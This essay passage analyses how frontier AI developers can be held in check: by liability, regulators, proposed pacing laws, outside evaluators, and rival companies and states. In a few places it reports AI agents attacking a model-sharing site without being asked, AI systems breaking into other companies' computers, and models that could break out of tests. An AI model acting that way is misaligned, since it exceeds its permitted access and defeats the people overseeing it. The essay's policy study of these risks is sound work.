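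Andreessen's argument doesn't depend on developers being virtuous. He thinks the best moral defence of markets is that they give peaceful work to people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions". He expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and many other causes, so he believes that any slowing of AI will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". He blames the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until someone shows it is safe, for the failure to build more nuclear power stations. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the essay in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a conversation their firm reposted on its website on 1 January 2026.

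The nuclear example also appears in From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress*, which compares existing regulation to a spider's web that traps each new industry. The essay claims that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has banned new nuclear plants for 50 years, but the commission licensed two new reactors in Georgia in 2012, and both now produce electricity. The essay gives no source for its claim that regulation has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans.

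Still, its phrase "invisible graveyard" describes a real problem. Officials have a personal reason to be too cautious, because they will face the victims' families if they approve a harmful drug but will never meet the people a good drug would have saved if they delay it.

A more careful defence appeared in City Journal early in 2026, in an essay on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Hao accuses AI companies of exploiting workers and natural resources. The essay acknowledges that AI has drawbacks, including a heavy demand for electricity, but argues that the harm of not building it should be counted too. If AI helps radiologists find cancers they would otherwise miss, refusing to develop it would also hurt people. That harm is easier to overlook than the low pay of workers who label data, because nobody can interview the patients whose cancers AI would have found.

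This is a fair argument against a ban. It is weaker against an inspection or a test before release, because the cancer detector would probably still exist. The essay mainly argues against moratoriums on data centres, local vetoes and punitive taxes, and someone could oppose all of these and still want an outsider to be able to stop a dangerous release.

### Who keeps the gains

Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create. He concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio".

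Nordhaus made the estimate in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), using data on American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. He couldn't value each invention separately, so he used productivity, prices and profits. When a better method lowers a firm's costs, the firm may keep the saving as profit, or competition may force it to pass the saving on to customers through lower prices. The innovator's share is the extra profit divided by the total saving.

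He estimated that share at about 7% initially, shrinking by about a fifth each year as competitors catch up. An innovator who first keeps seven cents of every dollar saved would keep less than one cent ten years later, while customers would go on benefiting. Over the whole life of the innovation, the innovator's share comes to about 2.2%.

This is good evidence that innovation usually helps people other than the innovator. But the figure is an average for a whole economy, and a particular company may keep far more or far less. It doesn't show how the other 98% is divided, so some workers could still have lost a lot. Productivity figures also miss most harm to bystanders, and fifty years of data can't account for kinds of disaster that have never happened.

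The estimate may even strengthen the case for restraint. Developers that receive only a small part of the benefits have too little reason to innovate, which is an argument for subsidies. But if they also bear only a small part of the harm, they will tend to take too little care. A company that keeps two cents of each dollar of benefit it creates can also still decide whom to serve and what to release.

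### The price of a year's delay

Delay can kill. European regulators gave a favourable opinion on the first malaria vaccine in 2015, but the World Health Organization recommended its wide use only in 2021, after pilot programmes in three African countries. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children.

Suppose that AI will lead to a treatment that prevents a million deaths a year, and that a restriction on frontier models delays the treatment by one year. A million people die whom the treatment would have saved. If a delay causes *D* deaths and removes a fraction *f* of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill *H* people, it saves lives on average when the probability of that catastrophe without the delay is greater than *D*/(*f* × *H*).

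| Deaths in the catastrophe | Break-even probability if the delay removes all the risk | Break-even probability if it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (almost everyone) | 0.0125% | 0.125% |
| 800 million | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| 80 million | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| 8 million | 12.5% | never worth it |

A year of extra testing is unlikely to remove all the risk, so the last column is more realistic. If the testing removes a tenth of the risk, the delay is worthwhile once the chance of extinction exceeds one in 800. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is far above that, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million should oppose the delay.

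A defender of the developers could reply that a million deaths is far too low an estimate for a year's delay to a technology that may transform medicine. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If the delay led to that many deaths, the break-even chance of extinction would rise to 7.5%, again assuming that the delay removes a tenth of the risk. Hubinger would still favour the delay, but many people would not.

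The calculation includes only deaths among people alive today, and including future generations would make extinction count for much more. But a delay that lets a more reckless rival take the lead might not reduce the risk, and might even increase it. The calculation also has to be repeated for each further year of delay, and another year is not justified once people have stopped learning anything from the pause. Andreessen is probably right that any slowing of AI would lead to some deaths, but that doesn't settle whether to slow it, because going ahead may lead to deaths too.

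### Courts, customers and reputation

Defenders of free development usually argue that the ordinary restraints on business are enough to hold developers accountable. A company that injures people has to pay them, one that cheats its customers loses them, and one with a bad reputation struggles to hire and to raise money.

These restraints can work. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise lost public trust, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. But California had also suspended the company's permits, so the restraint came partly from a public authority with the power to stop the cars.

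Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), say they think AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adapt to a new technology. If they are right, courts and regulators have time to learn from mistakes, which is a reason to expect existing institutions to cope. They favour making society more resilient to harm over confining AI to a few hands. Slow adoption gives less protection, though, against harms that don't depend on adoption, such as the 2026 break-ins in which AI systems got into other companies' computers.

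When a harm exceeds what a company could pay, the threat of a lawsuit also gives it too little reason to be careful. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. If a developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But the developer can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. A $2 billion safety measure that removed the danger would spare the public far more than it cost, but the developer would save money by going without it. A developer worth $1 trillion would have an expected loss of $10 billion and would pay for the measure, so liability restrains rich companies better than poor ones. The prospect of damages for human extinction can't restrain any company, since nobody would be left to sue.

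The people who run the company would die too, and they presumably want to live. This gives them a real reason to be careful, but it restrains them only if they judge the danger correctly, and when there are several developers, the most optimistic one decides whether to take the risk.

Nuclear power, the techno-optimists' favourite example of overregulation, never relied on ordinary liability. Private insurers wouldn't cover the worst possible accident, so in 1957 Congress limited what reactor operators would have to pay and promised public money for damages beyond their insurance. This shielded operators from part of the cost of a disaster, so safety depended more on licensing and inspection.

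In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way to strengthen liability. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If one such accident in a thousand would have caused $10 trillion of damage, the developer would owe an extra $10 billion. This should appeal to people who dislike permits, because developers could still act without asking anyone first. But it depends on small accidents happening before a catastrophic one.

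Andreessen writes that without market discipline "there is no limit to how crazy things can get". He means monopolies and government bodies, but the remark applies equally when the people harmed were never customers.

### Ambition without domination

People with a more moderate view admire ambitious people for their unusual projects but don't want them to rule anyone. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has paid for a clock inside a Texas mountain that is meant to run for 10,000 years. A committee would probably have spent the money on something more sensible, and the world would be a little less interesting. Some projects that look just as eccentric turn out to be very useful, and nobody can reliably predict which ones.

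John Stuart Mill defended eccentricity on similar grounds in *On Liberty* (1859), but he refused to applaud a strong man of genius who seizes the government of the world. Mill wrote, "All he can claim is, freedom to point out the way." Andreessen also lists monopolies and cartels among his enemies, though he trusts markets to prevent them.

This view is a good argument against a counterweight that can veto any project it finds odd, wasteful or arrogant. It doesn't apply when other people can't refuse a project's consequences. Anyone can ignore the clock, but nobody can opt out of a pandemic that a model helped to cause, and a hospital that depends on one developer can't easily switch to another. Admirers of unusual projects also have their own reason to want a counterweight, since a developer that controlled a tool all other inventors needed could decide which of their projects went ahead.

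## Government as the counterweight

A developer that promises to slow down can't make its rivals do the same. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of breaking such a promise, there is a 41% chance that at least one will, by the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. Since every company can work this out, each has a reason to move first. A government can weaken that reason because it can fine or close even a company that made no promise. The companies could try to bind one another by contract, but competition law might require them to get the government's permission first.

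Amodei has reached the same conclusion about his own industry: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

But no single government can bind every developer in the world. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, objects that an American law would leave Chinese companies free to continue. A country can set terms for foreign models sold to its own people, but it will struggle to enforce them once someone publishes the weights. The claim that only government can bind everyone therefore holds only within one country's borders, although most of the leading developers are American.

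### What Amodei proposes

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the work of building better AI. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

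He suggested three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step at once.

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He had already asked in June for the government to have the power to block or reverse a model's release. According to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026), he limited that power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The November outline also covers what a company does before release. This matters because an unreleased model can still break out of a test or help build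 its successor.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five parts:

- A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if they found an unacceptable risk.
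- Evaluators would have much the same access as employees. The precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.
- A much more capable model could not help to build later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- An agency would set thresholds of capability and block any model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety. Amodei suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, but doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

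Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model with the help of its existing AI, and its newest model would do the work twice as fast. If the company can use the newest model immediately, the next one is ready in 60 days. With a 90-day wait, the company does three-quarters of the work at the old speed and finishes the rest in 15 days, for a total of 105 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would bring the total to 67 days in this example.

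The effect grows as AI improves. If the newest model could build its successor in ten days, a 90-day wait would stretch that to about 93 days, and a 14-day wait to about 23 days. The rule therefore slows a runaway process much more than a gradual one. But someone has to decide which models count as much more capable, or a company could make a series of small improvements and put each to work immediately. The exemption for safety work is another weak point, because research that makes a model follow instructions better often makes it more useful too.

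Part of the proposal has already been tried. Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Customers could not have learned this from using the products. But Anthropic kept much of the evidence secret for commercial reasons, Diario TI reports.

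In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports the outline but doubts that it is strong enough to constrain companies. He says they have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, to protect their intellectual property. He also thinks a company could easily game a risk report, and says Anthropic wrote one safety document for California's law and keeps another for its real decisions. A legal right of entry would help evaluators get access, but it would do less to prevent reports that are accurate and formally complete but useless.

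Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a law that goes further. Their bill would ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable".

### What OpenAI proposes

Hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. They write that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

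They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a yardstick. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, and better models have lower perplexity. Any developer can calculate it, and Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure. But trial and error can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss a dangerous advance.

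The two proposals differ most over who enforces the limits. Amodei's would let an official stop a training run, internal use or a release. Altman and Brockman rely on standards agreed among companies and give government no specific role, as Diario TI notes. Under their proposal, no official could stop a company that broke its word, so the original problem would remain.

In September, Altman welcomed a federal legislative framework but said companies should start work without waiting for one, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also warned that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else.

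### What officials can stop now

The table compares both proposals with the main rules that exist or will soon take effect.

| Rule | Who can inspect | Who can stop an act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Government testers, licensed firms and evaluators inside each company | Regulators could block training, internal use or release | Liability for harm would continue alongside the new rules |
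| OpenAI's memo | No official named | No official named | None |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state | No official | Up to $1 million per violation |
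| New York (from January 2027) | Developers report to an office in the state's financial regulator | No official | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | An outside auditor | Nobody outside the company | None |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department can cut off foreign access | Fines and prison |

The European Union has the strongest powers written for AI. Its heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A developer with $50 billion in sales could be fined $1.5 billion there, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. But while the Commission can take a model off the European market, it can't stop the developer from training a successor in San Francisco.

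California and New York mainly require disclosure. Their laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and California applies its heaviest duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois also has a law for frontier developers. Disclosure gives journalists, investors and courts information they can use, but a developer that has honestly described a risk is still allowed to take it.

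The White House accord is weaker still. President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to VandeHei and Allen. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump had rejected a slowdown, telling people that "whoever wins AI wins". Even if a government is the only body able to bind every developer, it may prefer not to.

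Yet the US Commerce Department had already used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House had reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call this way of governing "presidential regulation", a term they borrow. It is quick, but nobody outside the talks can tell what the companies conceded or whether the next company will get the same terms. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to set up an expert agency instead.

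An agency would also need money. The think tank IFP recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Anthropic raised nearly a thousand times as much in its share offering in November. If an agency is slow, the rule about deadlines determines whether a model can be released. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but can't block it, and developers may release it anyway if the agency runs out of time. Such a rule restrains developers only to the extent that the agency has enough staff to finish its evaluations on time. The opposite rule, under which developers can't release a model until the agency approves it, would let an underfunded agency hold up every useful model by failing to act.

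### Who gains from the rules

Developers have commercial as well as public-spirited reasons to ask for rules. Anthropic completed the largest initial share offering on record on 19 November, worth $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his outline, WPXI reports. The outline may have had nothing to do with the rise, but a company with that much at stake has reasons to prefer rules that it can meet and its competitors can't.

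The economist George Stigler explained in 1971 why industries often get the regulation they want. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established company and cost each customer a few dollars, so the companies hire lobbyists and the customers never notice. After Congress put trucking under federal licensing in 1935, new carriers had to show that the public needed their service, and existing carriers could object. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century railways, which used federal regulation to guarantee their profits.

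David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes the same accusation against Amodei. He calls the costs of compliance "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they take up 0.04% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in sales, but 50% for a start-up with $40 million. Sacks also fears that pre-release testing would cause delays. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he has called it a "DMV for AI", after the American motor-vehicle offices notorious for their queues.

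The obvious reply is to exempt small companies, and Amodei says the law should apply only to frontier companies. Sacks partly agrees. In October, he wrote that some of the ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that the draft set the threshold at 10^25 calculations. That is about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

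A rough calculation supports him. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second needs about seven million hours to do 10^25. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the training run costs $14 million, which a promising start-up can raise. A run of 10^26 costs $140 million and a run of 10^27 costs $1.4 billion, so either of those lines would spare nearly all small firms today. But computing keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the $14 million run will cost $3.5 million in four years, and a fixed line will take in companies that nobody meant to regulate. To avoid this, Congress could set the line at, say, a tenth of the largest known training run, or add a revenue test like California's.

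So an exemption can solve the problem of fixed costs, but it leaves a gap in safety. Small models can be dangerous too, as VandeHei and Allen note, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. If a $14 million model could one day help someone make a virus, exempting it would protect the start-up but put the virus's potential victims at risk. The law could exempt small firms from most of the paperwork but still require a publicly funded test for the few most serious dangers.

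Anthropic's lobbying gives its critics more evidence than its essays do. Amodei writes that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. But according to Diario TI, the October draft would have overridden state laws. Diario TI also quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI as saying that the company lobbies for minimal oversight. Critics thus accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that are too broad and too weak, and both charges could be true. A large company might gain from paperwork that burdens start-ups and from an agency too weak to block the company's models.

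The terms of a proposed rule are a better guide to whom it would help than its supporters' motives. Requiring reports on training runs above 10^25 operations costs small firms more in proportion to their size, so the requirement deserves suspicion when a large firm proposes it. A power to block the most advanced training runs would fall almost entirely on the leading companies, so one that sincerely asks for it is probably not trying to enrich itself. But even that power could help whichever company is already ahead if the agency held back competitors that were trying to catch up.

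### A game or a player

Some opponents would reject even a well-drafted law because they consider the state more dangerous than any company. Buterin says government should be "a game, not a player". In this view, it should maintain the rules under which people and companies pursue their own aims, without competing itself.

An agency that applies the same published test to every frontier model fits this rule, but a government that owns the best model or picks which company will own it does not. Buterin worries in particular about the state and the large companies merging. If they acted as one, citizens could no longer turn to the government with a complaint against a company, or to products and newspapers outside the government's control with a complaint against the government.

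Andreessen says he has seen the beginnings of such a merger. PJ Media reports him saying that Biden administration officials told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and that he shouldn't fund start-ups. He admits to paraphrasing some of it, and his firm stood to lose from such a policy. There is a better-documented case in the neighbouring chip industry, where the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025. The US government now regulates Intel's competitors while profiting when Intel does well.

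In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the state to take more control of frontier AI regardless of what anyone says. Governments have absorbed powerful technologies from tanks to supercomputers because they won't tolerate private rivals to their monopoly of force. He takes the security risks seriously, but fears that frontier AI will end up controlled by intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. He wants security measures that distribute some power as well as concentrating it.

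Nationalisation would be the furthest step. Public managers would not need to please investors, and domestic companies would stop racing one another. The United States government took over the railways in 1917 and returned them in 1920, and in 1946 Congress made nuclear material a public monopoly. But when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do it.

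That ruling suggests that a president who wanted to seize an AI company would need Congress. He could take some lesser steps without it, such as signing a large contract or securing privileged access to unreleased models. These could give officials much of the control that ownership would, with less public debate. A government that ran the leading AI system would also be inspecting itself. An official planning a power grab would already have both the army and the exclusive access that 80,000 Hours warns about.

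### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell which side is checking the other. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department. The contract ruled out using Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the military be free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

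He threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that can compel companies to serve national defence. He also threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, which would bar it from defence work. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that the military could not do without the product and the other that it was too dangerous to use. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label, which the government had previously used only for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

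Each side said it was restraining the other. The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the country defends itself, and that a supplier should not veto military operations, just as an engine maker doesn't choose where the aircraft fly. Anthropic replied that "lawful" was a weak limit because surveillance law dates from before software could read and combine the records of a whole population. It also argued that a company may decline to sell its product for a purpose it thinks wrong.

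Both had a point. An unelected executive shouldn't decide what an army may do, and a government that can ruin a supplier for refusing a contract term has a good deal of unchecked power. Anthropic's refusal was also a fragile protection for the public. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Altman said it contained similar limits, but a less scrupulous supplier might have asked for none.

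The courts provided a check that neither side could. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case. The courts could rule on whether the punishment was legal, but only Congress can write the missing rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

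The dispute also raises a problem for Amodei's outline. If officials had already had the power to block training and release, someone in the administration could have threatened to find Anthropic's next model unsafe unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms. Such a finding would have been much harder to challenge than a label, because a court would have hesitated to second-guess experts on a technical question.

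### Dividing the overseer's power

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him calling the regulator the plan's single point of failure. His complaint is a little unfair, since Amodei's June proposal called for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But someone has to operate a safeguard, and Madison's answer was to give that person the means and a motive to do so.

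A government could start by separating jobs that conflict. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. By the same reasoning, the agency that tests AI models should not buy them, run them for the army or be responsible for beating China. It could also have the right to examine a model but not to copy its weights, so that an official who abused the position could delay a developer but could not use its technology.

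An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays it. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, more than twice the budget that IFP recommends for CAISI. Madison would have called Accenture's independence nominal because Anthropic pays it.

An experiment in India suggests a remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit regardless of actual emissions. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and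 the factories cut their pollution. Frontier developers could likewise pay into a fund and have no say in who inspects them. But with so few companies and qualified evaluators, random assignment would leave more room for personal ties than it did in Gujarat.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. That authority's members pay for it, and a federal agency supervises it. A similar body for AI would keep daily decisions away from politicians but bring the industry closer to those decisions, and the large developers would presumably dominate a body that they funded. Sacks makes the opposite objection, calling the "self" in self-regulation a "fig leaf" for a new government agency.

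*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) extends the separation of powers beyond government. It treats advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, government and companies, and spreads authority among the four so that none can dominate the rest. The idea has the merit of treating government as another power that needs checking. But counting an AI system as a separate actor could help its owner avoid blame for what the system does, and most of the restraint would still have to come from ordinary institutions such as courts, legislatures and state governments.

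Amodei proposes keeping state laws and ordinary liability in force, which would divide power in a more familiar way. If a federal agency went easy on a favoured company, a state attorney general or an injured customer could still bring a case. Companies dislike the expense of answering to several authorities, and some of that expense is waste, but the arrangement also means that a developer has to capture more than one authority to escape oversight.

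Dividing the power to stop a model is harder, because the division can let dangerous models through. Suppose an agency and an independent panel each catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both must agree to block a model, they will miss 19% of dangerous models and wrongly block 1% of safe ones. If either can block alone, they will miss 1% of dangerous models and wrongly block 19% of safe ones.

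A law could avoid some of this trade-off by letting either body order a two-week halt, with its reasons in writing. Both would have to agree to a longer halt, and a court could review it. An official who wanted to punish a company could then halt its work for only two weeks before having to persuade someone who doesn't work for him.

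## Rival developers and rival states

A counterweight can be a rival company as well as a public authority. Two of today's leading AI companies began as attempts to provide one, because their founders thought the existing developers were too powerful or too careless.

### Someone other than Google

In May 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection drawn mainly from the later court case between the two men. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In February 2016, Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and said its progress was causing him extreme mental stress.

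A month later, Greg Brockman explained the theory behind OpenAI. If many AI agents had about the same capabilities, he wrote, "they could keep any one bad actor in check." This depends on capabilities staying roughly equal, but Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, had already told his colleagues that they should share less of their science as they got closer to building powerful AI. If OpenAI stopped sharing, it could restrain Google only by keeping up with it.

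Keeping up took billions of dollars, and in 2017 OpenAI's founders quarrelled over who would control the company that would raise the money. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. He proposed to control the company at first and lose that control as the board grew. Sutskever and Brockman replied that this gave him a path to absolute control of AGI (AI with general abilities like a person's), when the point of OpenAI was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They also credited Altman with counterbalancing Musk inside the company. Musk left in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI (now SpaceXAI), in 2023. OpenAI selected and published the emails while Musk was suing it, but the court filings include the same exchange.

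Altman's first plan for OpenAI had a similar weakness. When it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires.

### Anthropic's race to the top

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and gave a different reason for competing. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research on powerful AI requires powerful models, because some dangers may appear only as systems approach human ability and some safety methods don't work on small models. It adds that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need them to prove it.

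Anthropic knew that another competitor might make other developers hurry. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, then began releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Rivals can end a developer's decision to hold back a model by releasing better models of their own.

Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which developers would compete to be safer. In September 2023 it published a policy committing it to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready for a more capable model. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Dubach objects in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could explain the resemblance. The British government had asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit that November,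 so the timing fits both explanations.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company's main justification was a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on what every developer does. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this has not happened yet.

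The company set out to raise its rivals' standards but later cited those rivals as a reason to promise less. It still takes some steps alone, such as later adopting the 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next. It has also promised to meet stricter standards if it is confident that the relevant competitors are meeting them too.

### What the new rivals changed

OpenAI's success ended the prospect of Google developing the technology alone. It also made Google less cautious. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but opened a version to the general public only in 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Customers benefited from the rivalry, but the episode suggests that Google could wait only while nobody threatened its business.

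Anthropic added a published safety policy that others could copy, and perhaps some pressure to copy it. The case for xAI is harder to make. By the time Musk founded it, Google already had two strong competitors, so a fourth company did little to prevent a monopoly. xAI did add another developer that could release a harmful model without anyone else's agreement, the situation that produces the unilateralist's curse.

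One reader of *OpenAI Email Archives* concludes that the founders made things much worse by joining the AI race in order to steer it, and should have refused to hasten AI at all. Altman would presumably answer that Google would have built it anyway. There is no way to test how much later Google would have done so without OpenAI.

### What competition can restrain

OpenAI's researchers were among the first to benefit from its rivalry with Google. OpenAI had offered each member of its founding team $175,000. In December 2015, Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make them all large counteroffers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI added $100,000 to each offer the day after its launch. An employee with another job offer can also object to a dangerous project at less personal risk.

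Customers have similar protection if they can really go elsewhere. But Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. A hospital that changed models because it distrusted its cloud company might find the new model running on the same company's computers. The hospital would also have to move its records, retrain its staff and check its security again.

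Competition can undermine a developer's refusal whether the refusal is good or bad. When Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own agreement the same day. Competition also does little for people who are neither customers nor employees, just as competition between supermarkets does little for people living downstream of the waste they dump in a river.

Vitalik Buterin's distinction between common motive and common agency helps explain this. Companies have a common motive when each separately wants the same thing, such as profit, and common agency when a single decision-maker controls what they do. Ten independent bakeries that all use cheaper flour have a common motive, while ten branches of one chain that use it on orders from head office have common agency.

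Breaking up the chain would remove the common agency, but the ten new owners might all still buy the cheap flour. Similarly, splitting a frontier developer into three would stop one chief executive from deciding for all three companies, but each would still want to release the best model first. The split might even strengthen that motive, because a company that slowed down would have two more competitors ready to overtake it.

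Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, worries about a "digital monoculture" in which a few American companies build nearly identical systems with the same blind spots. For years these companies have mostly pursued ever-larger language models. Another company doing the same would add a competitor without adding much variety, and its mistakes would likely resemble everyone else's.

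### Remedies from competition policy

Corrigan says large technology companies can squeeze smaller ones in four areas: computing power, data, access to models and product distribution. Governments have remedies for most of these, and each remedy reduces a different kind of power.

| Remedy | Power it reduces | Power it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | One owner's power over several developers | The shared motive to race |
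| Separating cloud providers from model developers | A cloud company's power over rivals that rent its computers | Each developer's power over its own releases |
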